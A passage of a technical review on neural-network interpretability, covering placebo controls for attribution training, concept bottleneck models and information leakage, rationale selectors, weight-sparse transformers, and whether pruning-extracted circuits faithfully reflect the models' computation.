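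Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests, including those by Shrestha and colleagues, were unfair to grounding methods. The models receive a list of objects detected by a separate program instead of the raw picture, and that program often misses or misidentifies things. If the question is about a cow and the list contains no cow, rewarding the model for attending to the cow's location teaches it nothing useful.

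In GQA, a dataset whose questions refer to labelled objects, only 30% of the training questions and 26 to 27% of the test questions came with all the relevant information. The usual way of marking relevant objects compares only their locations. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

Reich and Schultz corrected the training data by adding the missing information and marking only objects that matched in content. They then tested on questions for which the detected objects were complete. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to UpDn's accuracy on these questions when the common answers had shifted. AttAlign pulls the model's attention weights towards the marked objects.

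| Method | Original training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |

A separate measure of whether the models relied on relevant objects also improved more with the corrected data. The quality of the marks also mattered separately. When Reich and Schultz kept the added information but marked objects by location only, accuracy on these questions was lower by 0.4 points for SCR, 0.7 for HINT, 2.2 for AttAlign and 2.4 for VisFIS. This comparison is a partial placebo because it changes only the targets.

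The reply shows that poor data can hide a real benefit, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The 8-point gain on VQA-CPv2 still appeared with random regions, so it can be explained without better grounding. HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues tested, also gained the least from the corrections. Adding the missing information without any grounding method raised UpDn from 55.9% to 62.5%, a larger gain than any grounding method then added. On VQA-HAT, where people asked the questions freely and the object labels were sparser, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit. They could not tell whether the labels or the type of question was responsible.

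### Placebo controls in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested placebo targets in several kinds of model, and most found that real targets worked better. *GazeAct* (2026) recorded where people looked while operating a robot remotely, then trained the robot's controller to attend to the same places. The control targets were attention spread evenly, attention to the centre of the image, and attention to places that a general saliency program picked out. The results suggest that real gaze gave the controller useful information about the task that the other targets did not. The study measured task success, which is a measure of behaviour, so its results are better evidence than a change in attention maps would be.

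*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on records of where people looked in photographs. A control model was trained on the same records shuffled between images. Training on the real records made the model's saliency maps match human gaze better on all five measures, while training on the shuffled records did not. This rules out a general effect of training on gaze data, but the comparison measures only the saliency map. A model that learned only to display a different map would also match human gaze better after training on the real records than on the shuffled ones.

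In two other studies, training targets with little or no relevant content produced part of the gain. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained image classifiers to match their saliency to a mask. Using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave better results than no mask, although brightness carries little information about what the object is. Masks that the system learned for the task gave better results still. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models that learned to write an explanation with each classification. Explanations made of random words improved accuracy, possibly by acting as noise that discouraged overfitting, and coherent explanations improved it more. In both studies, comparing the real targets only with no targets would have exaggerated how much their content mattered.

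Some studies still have no placebo. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) trained text classifiers to put their attention on words that people had highlighted. The attention maps became more plausible on all three datasets, while accuracy stayed about the same. This could happen whether training changed the classifiers' computation or only the explanation they display. Dembinsky and colleagues also leave the placebo test, training towards deliberately uninformative maps, to future work.

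A placebo tests whether the content of the targets mattered, but not whether the model had to learn it through its attributions. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) adds a control for this. Its comparison models used the same outlines of the relevant objects only to alter the training images, for instance by swapping in another picture's background, with no attribution loss. If such a model did as well as one trained on attributions, the benefit would come from the outlines rather than the attribution loss. The clothing experiment suggests this, since training on cut-out garments raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, three times the best gain from penalising the maps.

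## Experiments that put concepts or rationales on the path to the output

Developers can build a network that has to compute its answer from the explanation, instead of penalising an explanation measured from outside the network. Such an explanation can't be only for display, but it may still not mean what people think it means.

### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two parts. The first part, g, takes an input x, such as a knee x-ray, and scores several concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs". The second part, f, receives only those scores and predicts the answer, such as how severe the arthritis is. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input affects the answer only through the concept scores.

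Each training example needs the true concept values c as well as the correct answer y. Joint training then minimises

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L_Y is the task loss, and the legibility loss is the sum of L_Cⱼ over all concepts, where L_Cⱼ is the penalty for a wrong score on concept j. Sequential training fits g to the concepts first and then trains f on g's scores. Independent training fits f to the true concept values, so f first receives g's scores at test time. Only joint training lets the task loss change the concept scores.

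Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee x-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The arthritis error is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Arthritis error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
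| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts predicted beside the answer | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last model was trained with an extra loss for predicting the concepts, but it didn't use those predictions to compute its answer. Koh and colleagues point out that editing a predicted concept in such a model has no effect on the answer, so the predictions are only a display. This model was also the most accurate on birds, so accuracy doesn't show whether a model's answer depends on its predicted concepts.

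A test with misleading backgrounds gives some evidence that the bottleneck changed what the answers depended on. Each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the species wrong, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the background is a poor guide to it. But the bottleneck models were still wrong about half the time, and they scored about 7% of the attributes wrongly, twice as many as on the original photographs. The background may still have affected the attribute scores, but the pasted pictures may also have been harder to recognise.

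### How a concept score can encode the answer

Suppose a jointly trained model has to tell sparrows from robins, and its only concept is "has wings". Every bird has wings, so the concept is useless for the task. But the network could give every sparrow a score of 0.91 and every robin a score of 0.93. A person would read both scores as "yes", while f could classify every bird correctly by answering "robin" above 0.92 and "sparrow" below it.

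The concept loss barely penalizes this. If the concept loss is cross-entropy, it averages 0.08344 for the two scores, compared with 0.08338 if every bird scores 0.92. Without the code, f could do no better than chance, and the task loss would be about 0.69 with equal numbers of each species. With the code, the task loss can fall almost to zero. The code would therefore give a lower total loss in joint training than a uniform score of 0.92 unless λ were about 12,000 or more. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

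An intervention would confirm that the wing score is a mediator, since raising it from 0.91 to 0.93 changes the answer from "sparrow" to "robin". But the score is transmitting the species, not whether the bird has wings. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information beyond what the concept's name means. They measure it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms:

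Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Ĉᵢ is the model's score for concept i, Cᵢ is the concept's true value, Y is the correct answer and Cⱼ is another concept. In the example, I(Cᵢ; Y) is zero because having wings doesn't distinguish the species. I(Ĉᵢ; Y) is one bit, which is enough to distinguish two equally likely species. If the wing score also revealed the beak's shape, that would be inter-concept leakage.

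### Measuring leakage

Three measures published in 2025 turn this idea into a number. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, subtract I(Cᵢ; Y) from I(Ĉᵢ; Y) and divide by the total uncertainty about the answer. The wing score gets the maximum of 1. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, compare how well the answer can be predicted from the true concepts alone and from the true concepts plus the model's scores:

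I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, so the example again gives one bit. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. A guess between two birds is right half the time, so the example gives a surplus of 50 percentage points.

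These measures can give different results. If the full list of true concepts already determines the answer, the measures of Makonnen and Kalampalikis must be zero, even if one concept's score secretly encodes the answer. Parisini's measure is computed for one concept at a time, so it would still detect this.

Parisini and colleagues used their measure to compare pairs of models with almost identical concept and task scores. They then gave each model the true concept values and measured the gap between its accuracy and the higher accuracy of any second part trained on true values from the start. In one pair, trained on simple computer-generated scenes, both models got every concept right and differed only in λ. The gap was zero for the model with a λ of 0.1 and 67 percentage points for the one with a λ of 0.01. Similar pairs on two other artificial datasets had gaps of 0 and 30 points, and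 0 and 14 points. Across eight datasets, the task leakage measure correlated with this gap at 0.49 to 0.84.

Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10 the models often learned the task poorly. Estimating leakage is also difficult. Makonnen and colleagues created artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, and their estimates generally rose and fell with it. But the estimates depended on the kind of classifier used, and some were negative, although an amount of information can't be negative.

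### A stricter bottleneck

An ordinary bottleneck requires each score to encode its concept, but the score can also carry other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss. They add a loss that pulls each internal score towards a fixed value for its concept, such as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". They also add random noise to the scores during training, which would obscure a difference as small as that between 0.91 and 0.93.

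To test this, they left some properties of the images off the concept list and measured how much information the internal scores contained about them. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of theirs. The first two columns of figures show what share of the uncertainty about useful missing properties the scores removed, on average.

| Dataset | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
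|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that described its other properties. The ordinary bottleneck almost always succeeded, so its concept scores must have contained information about the shape. When the stricter loss removed this extra information, accuracy fell sharply. But on CIFAR-10 the stricter loss removed very little, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is hard when images vary a lot. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that ordinary bottlenecks leak than that the stricter loss can stop leakage in photographs.

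Some of the leaked information was irrelevant to the task, such as the scene's orientation in Shapes3D. The ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it. Leakage can therefore occur because nothing in training discourages it, even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Binary concepts

Another remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, so that 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but lowering accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues note that earlier work found leakage even with binary concepts, though it was weaker. Parisini and colleagues, however, treat leakage in their binary models as zero by definition.

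The difference probably arises because the binary models in Parisini's study also use independent training. Rounding limits how much information a score can carry, but f can still learn to use g's mistakes if it learns from g's scores. Suppose two species both have forked tails, but g often misses the fork in one of them. If f learns from g's binary scores, it can learn that a missing fork suggests that species. If f learns from the true values, as in independent training, the fork is always present, so f can't learn a code based on g's mistakes.

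Even a perfect binary score may not show that the network detected the concept. In the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues set each species' concept labels by majority vote, so if most crows had black wings, every crow counted as having them. A network could then recognise a crow first and infer black wings from the species. The score would match the concept label on every picture, so no leakage measure would detect a problem. But the score would only indicate that the bird looks like a black-winged species, and the explanation would reverse the order of the computation by presenting the wings as evidence for the species.

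### When a person corrects a concept

A bottleneck lets a person correct the model's reasoning. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can change the bone spur score and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the arthritis error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its second part had been trained on true values.

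Corrections can also make a leaky model less accurate. In the earlier example, the model answers "robin" if someone confirms that a sparrow has wings and sets the score to 1. Confirming the wings of every bird would lower its accuracy from 100% to 50%, because each correct value erases the code. A joint knee model with a λ of 0.01 also had slightly higher error when it received the true concepts. Almudévar and colleagues found that an ordinary bottleneck's errors could also increase after several corrections.

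A model can respond poorly to corrections for reasons other than leakage, although Parisini and colleagues conclude that a poor response always indicates it. They also conclude that a good response doesn't rule leakage out. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when f was a single linear layer, even in the independent model, and could not explain why. The form of the scores also affects the response. The joint bird model passed logits to f, and a concept that is certainly present has an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues had to substitute a high value from the training data. A version that passed probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

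### Side channels and the case for leakage

Lists of concepts are rarely complete. Kalampalikis and colleagues give the example of a clothing classifier that can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover because its only relevant concept is "tops". A side channel can carry the missing, unlabelled information, but Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can then cleanly edit a single concept, because the side channel may carry the same concept. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore regularise the side channel so that the model favours the concepts, and they restrict which concepts can affect which answers.

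Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable. An independent bottleneck trained with only 22 of the 112 bird attributes identified the species correctly 47.61% of the time. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled units did so 73.31% of the time. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well (93.65 for the hybrid and 93.90 for the bottleneck, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

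Hybrid models with many unlabelled units usually respond badly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid responded well after training with an added loss that measures the task error when every concept score is replaced with its true value. The same loss also worked on an ordinary network with no concept loss. Training repeatedly overwrote certain units with concept values, so the network learned to use those units for the concepts, and the units themselves came to track the concepts with a score of 80.79.

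On this view, leakage is harmless if the extra information fills gaps in the concept list and stays separate from the part that a correction overwrites. In the bird example, the model could keep the wing score free of other information and put its clue about the species in another unit, so confirming the wings would do no harm.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the hybrid used the concepts in much the same way as the independent bottleneck. On average across species, 4.31 of the five units with the largest final-layer weights were the same in both models. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random seeds, but only 2.01 between the bottleneck and a hybrid trained without the extra loss.

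The experiments make a good case that leakage and useful corrections are compatible. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because a unit with a small weight can still matter if its activation varies a lot, and 500 small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. The hybrid's 26-point advantage in accuracy must also come from information outside the 22 concept labels, so some of the reasons for its answers are unlabelled. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage explains its predictions only partly. But such a model's answers depend only on its concepts, so the concepts explain those answers, including the wrong ones.

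### Rationales that encode the answer

In text models, the explanation on the path to the output is often a rationale, a small selection of words from the input. A selector network reads the whole text and picks the words, and a predictor network receives only those words and gives the answer. The selector can still encode the answer in its choice of words. For example, it could pick a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor would learn the code and answer correctly, but a reader couldn't learn from the rationale why the review was positive. Even one word is enough for such a code, because choosing one word out of 100 can carry up to 6.6 bits of information and a positive or negative label requires only one.

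Yu, Chang and colleagues addressed this problem in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). They added a third network that tries to predict the answer from the words the selector left out, and they penalised the selector when that network succeeded. A selector that picks only punctuation leaves all the revealing words behind, so it incurs the penalty. They also had the selector predict the answer before choosing the words. They report that the two changes together kept accuracy high and produced more comprehensive rationales. With the second change, however, the chosen words may justify a prediction that the selector had already made for other reasons.

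In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed that training a selector and a predictor together allows the selection to encode the prediction. They instead trained the predictor on random subsets of the input, so that it learns what each subset usually implies and cannot learn the selector's code. If a selector used a lone comma to signal a review's sentiment, this predictor would be unsure, because commas are about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and its uncertainty would expose the code. They used such a predictor to check existing methods and to train a new selector, and had radiologists evaluate the new selector's explanations.

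This check can miss a subtler code. Suppose a review contains the words "good" and "bad", but its verdict depends on a star rating in the last line. The selector could read the rating and display "good" for four stars and "bad" for two. A predictor trained on random subsets would give the right answer from either word, even though the rating determined the verdict.

### Language models with built-in concepts

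Madsen and colleagues tried to apply the bottleneck idea to a large language model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B to fill in masked words. An automated system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice.

Their definition of faithfulness requires both agreement (the explanation predicts an intervention's effect) and validity (training has prepared the model for the intervention). For example, removing a word from the input is a valid intervention on Steerling-8B because its training included masked words throughout. Replacing the word with zeros might only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

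To explain an answer through concepts, Steerling-8B splits its final vector of activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The last step, from h to the logits, is linear, so each word's logit is the sum of the contributions from the three parts. Editing a concept while holding the other parts fixed changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount.

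That exactness is easy to achieve, however, because the remainder is defined as h − k − u. The parts add up to h whatever k and u contain. If a word's logit is 5 and the named and unnamed concepts contribute 2 and 2.5, the remainder contributes 0.5. If the named concepts contributed −7 instead, the remainder would contribute 9.5 and the sum would still be exact. The parts get their meaning only from training, which rewards k for matching the concept labels, randomly drops the remainder so that the model can't rely on it, and sometimes replaces k with a version built from the true labels to discourage leakage.

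Madsen and colleagues report that concepts accounted for 0.876 of the total size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's logits. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the example with a logit of 5, the measure would be 0.9, although named concepts supply only 0.4. In a separate test, a language model rated how well the words that each named concept promotes fit its description, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

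The drop in performance was moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the performance gap did not grow with scale while all four of their interpretability measures improved. The trend in the gap may look better than it is, because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models. They acknowledge that this probably raised those models' losses and made the later improvement look steeper.

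Their account of leakage also applies to the smaller bottlenecks. They separate causal faithfulness, which concerns what a variable does in the computation, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether its description is right. If a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender, its reported contribution to an answer can be correct, and editing it can have exactly the predicted effect, even though its name is incomplete. Similarly, overwriting the wing score shows that the answer depends on it, but finding out whether the score also encodes the species requires comparing the scores of birds that all have wings.

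## Experiments that make the network itself simpler

A concept bottleneck makes one layer of a network readable but doesn't simplify the rest. Other researchers have tried to simplify the whole network, usually by limiting how many connections it can use. People then read the same parts that compute the answer, which leaves little room for a separate explanation that plays no part in the computation. But someone still has to extract an explanation from the network, and that explanation may not match how the network computes its answer.

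### Softmax linear units

An early attempt changed the activation function. In an ordinary language model, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues multiplied each neuron's input by its softmax share, so that strongly driven neurons suppress the others in their layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) credit this change with increasing the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept, without reducing performance. However, the models also applied layer normalisation after the activation function, subtracting the average from a list of activations and dividing by their spread.

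For example, the new function turns the inputs (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Layer normalisation then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A pattern that looks too faint to matter can therefore reach the next layer at full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models passed some information along this way. If so, the new function did change the computation, but it made some neurons easier to interpret and other information harder to find.

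### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues restricted the connections instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with nearly all weights nonzero and reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

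This constraint has the same purpose as a legibility loss, although it isn't a term in the loss. A network can't meet it by adding a displayed explanation. Gao and colleagues also trained these models from scratch, so there was no earlier pathway that could have remained.

To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their pruning method gives every node (a neuron or other single activation channel) an on-off switch. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation whatever the input. Gradient descent adjusts the switches so that the model does the task well with as few nodes as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

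A circuit's size is the number of its edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. Circuits from a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes from the network severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

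A circuit for nested lists led to a more demanding test. A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets, and the circuit determines how many to write by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Because that average falls as a list gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that the complete model would write too few brackets after a long nested list, and it did. They also made it write too many by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These results are better evidence than the circuit's size because they come from testing the complete model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

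Sparse training clearly changed the connections, but it may have kept the algorithm and implemented it with fewer parts. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so they may average the brackets too. The same tokens (words or pieces of words) were also easy or hard for sparse and dense models to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random seeds.

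Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The dense model can answer without the sparse one, so the sparse one might be just a display. To test this, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect.

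### When pruning invents a circuit

In 2026, another researcher replicated the main result using small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The researcher then tested whether the circuits described what the complete models were doing.

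One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. The researcher then changed the correct answers, replacing "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". A language model has no reason to have learned this rule. Pruning still found a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Choosing which nodes to delete is itself a form of training, and here it seems to have built a mechanism from parts that served other purposes.

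Pruning also changed what some components did. In the complete model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence back to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because its remaining nodes were almost inactive except at names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the complete one.

A third test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun matching the first person's gender. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. That shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. On same-gender sentences, the complete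 model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero.

Layer normalisation was partly responsible. Suppose the complete model's final vector has a length of 10, and 2 units of it point towards the right answer. Normalisation divides those 2 units by the length, leaving 0.2. If a circuit keeps only 1 of the units but the vector's length falls to 1.25, the result is 0.8, so a weaker signal has a stronger effect. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the complete model's values, the circuits became much larger. They also handled the same-gender sentences better in the larger model, but worse in the smaller one.

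Pruning can also exploit nodes that cancel each other out. If five nodes add 4, 3, −2, −3 and −1 to a score, the total is 1, but keeping only the 4 and the −3 also gives 1. A commenter on the replication therefore suggested deleting many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, a test that a circuit relying on one convenient cancellation should fail.

The replication concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. One important difference from the original is that the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful.

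Gao and colleagues had acknowledged a related weakness, that their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, an experimenter replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on other inputs, and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. The nonsense task makes the sixteenfold difference harder to interpret, since that figure may partly measure pruning's ability to build a small working circuit in each kind of model. It doesn't refute the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted the complete model's mistakes.

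### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by not extracting circuits. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. Then they tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010, and restoring it only after quotation marks reduces that rise to 0.002. The rule "after quotation marks" then recovers 80% of the weight's effect. A rule counted as an interpretation if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half the text.

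| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The most informative comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same architecture and differ in the sparsity constraint. Individual weights tended to have larger effects in the sparse models, which could make those weights easier to describe, but the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

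This supports the view that sparse training changes the network itself and not just the results of pruning. But the network is still far from readable. At least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters without explaining how it works with other weights.

### Sparse attention in an existing model

Training from scratch is often too expensive, so Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with finished models and reduced the connections between words. An attention edge lets a head at one position read from another position. For each possible edge, they added a gate that is either fully open or fully closed. Merely shrinking the attention weights would not have been enough, because small weights can still carry information. They then solved a constrained problem:

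minimise Σₗ E[number of open edges in layer l], subject to T(θ) ≤ τ

T is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and τ is the highest value they would accept. In practice, training balances the two aims with the sum

Σₗ E[number of open edges in layer l] + λ(T(θ) − τ)

Here λ multiplies the task loss rather than the legibility loss, and it adjusts automatically during training. It grows when T rises above τ, which shifts training toward prediction, and shrinks when T falls below τ, which leads training to close more gates. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

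GPT-2's loss was 3.48 before this training, and the limit was 3.50. The final model used 0.22% of its attention edges. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, started with a loss of 2.25 and had a limit of 2.29. After training, it used 0.44% of its attention edges and largely kept its scores on a range of other tests.

The circuits became much smaller. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, nine attention heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, while the original needed 61. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

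Draye and colleagues also checked whether the sparse GPT-2 was just the original with its unimportant edges removed. They ranked the heads in each model by importance and found that the two lists of top heads overlapped by about 40 to 50%. That overlap is hard to judge without knowing how long the lists were. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random lists of 14 would overlap by about 10%, but two random lists of 60 by about 42%.

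The individual edges that the sparse model kept overlapped with the strongest edges in the same head of the original by 5 to 10%, compared with a chance level of 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that training reorganised the computation but kept some of the original mechanisms.

Some of the mismatch may reflect little change in the computation. Heads in the later layers of the original GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token of the text, but in the sparse model this attention fell to about zero from the sixth layer on. If that token provided little useful information, removing the attention to it would change the attention map much more than the computation.

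These circuit comparisons used the original models as the baseline, not copies given the same extra training without the sparsity penalty. The sparse GPT-2 trained for 1.2 million more steps, which could have changed the ranking of its heads even without the penalty. Draye and colleagues did fine-tune a dense control for a separate experiment with a small Llama model, but they used it to compare how accurately the models found information in long texts. The dense and sparse models scored 0.918 and 0.919 on one task, and 0.925 and 0.922 on the other.

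The missing control matters less for the number of edges, because ordinary attention gives every available token at least some weight and extra training alone wouldn't close the gates. Closed gates also stop information from flowing through connections it used before. The output pathway therefore changed, but it is unclear how much of the reorganisation came from the penalty.

### Pruning without training for sparsity

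People can also make a network sparse by pruning it, which means deleting weights after ordinary training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning makes an image classifier easier to understand. The study used no legibility loss, so nothing rewarded the network for readable internals. It is still useful here because it includes the control that the work on sparse attention circuits lacked.

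Zhang took a vision transformer trained on photographs from 1,000 classes, deleted 70% or 90% of its weights, and trained the remaining weights further to recover accuracy. The fine-tuned control kept all its weights and received the same further training. Zhang measured the modularity gap, which compares the connections between groups of weights in the real network with those in a shuffled copy. A larger gap means the groups are more separate.

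For each of 100 classes, Zhang also extracted a circuit that reproduced the model's decisions about whether an image belonged to that class. A circuit can look smaller just because it reproduces those decisions less accurately, so Zhang trimmed the circuits from every model to the same fidelity before comparing their sizes. The table shows the results for 70% pruning.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned control | Pruned and fine-tuned |
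|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| How well single neurons separate a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Change in circuit size, in percentage points of all nodes | – | +0.24 | +0.82 |

The weights became more modular, but the decisions did not become simpler. In the main comparison, which also included models with 90% of their weights removed, the original model's circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. The pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, a small increase where a decrease was expected.

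The pruned model's neurons separated the classes less well than the original model's. Fine-tuning alone caused a larger drop, and pruning reversed part of it. Without the fine-tuning-only control, the drop could have been wrongly attributed to pruning.

Several details of the extraction affected the comparison. Zhang prevented layer normalisation from amplifying what remained after nodes were removed, because otherwise the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original's. When training of the switches began with all the images from one class, the circuits of one heavily pruned model were 6.1 points larger than the original's, but when the images were shuffled, the difference was 1.46 points.

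To test whether the circuits were real, Zhang deleted 70% of the original model's weights without retraining it, then restored only the deleted weights inside one class's circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the classes' predicted probabilities, measured on a logarithmic scale. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator class, the deletion reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit returned it to 92%.

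Pruned models may need larger circuits simply because they are more fragile. They lose more accuracy than the original model when random nodes are replaced with their averages. Zhang repeated part of the size comparison using activations from other images instead of averages. One model with 70% of its weights removed still had larger circuits than the original, but one with 90% removed showed no clear difference.

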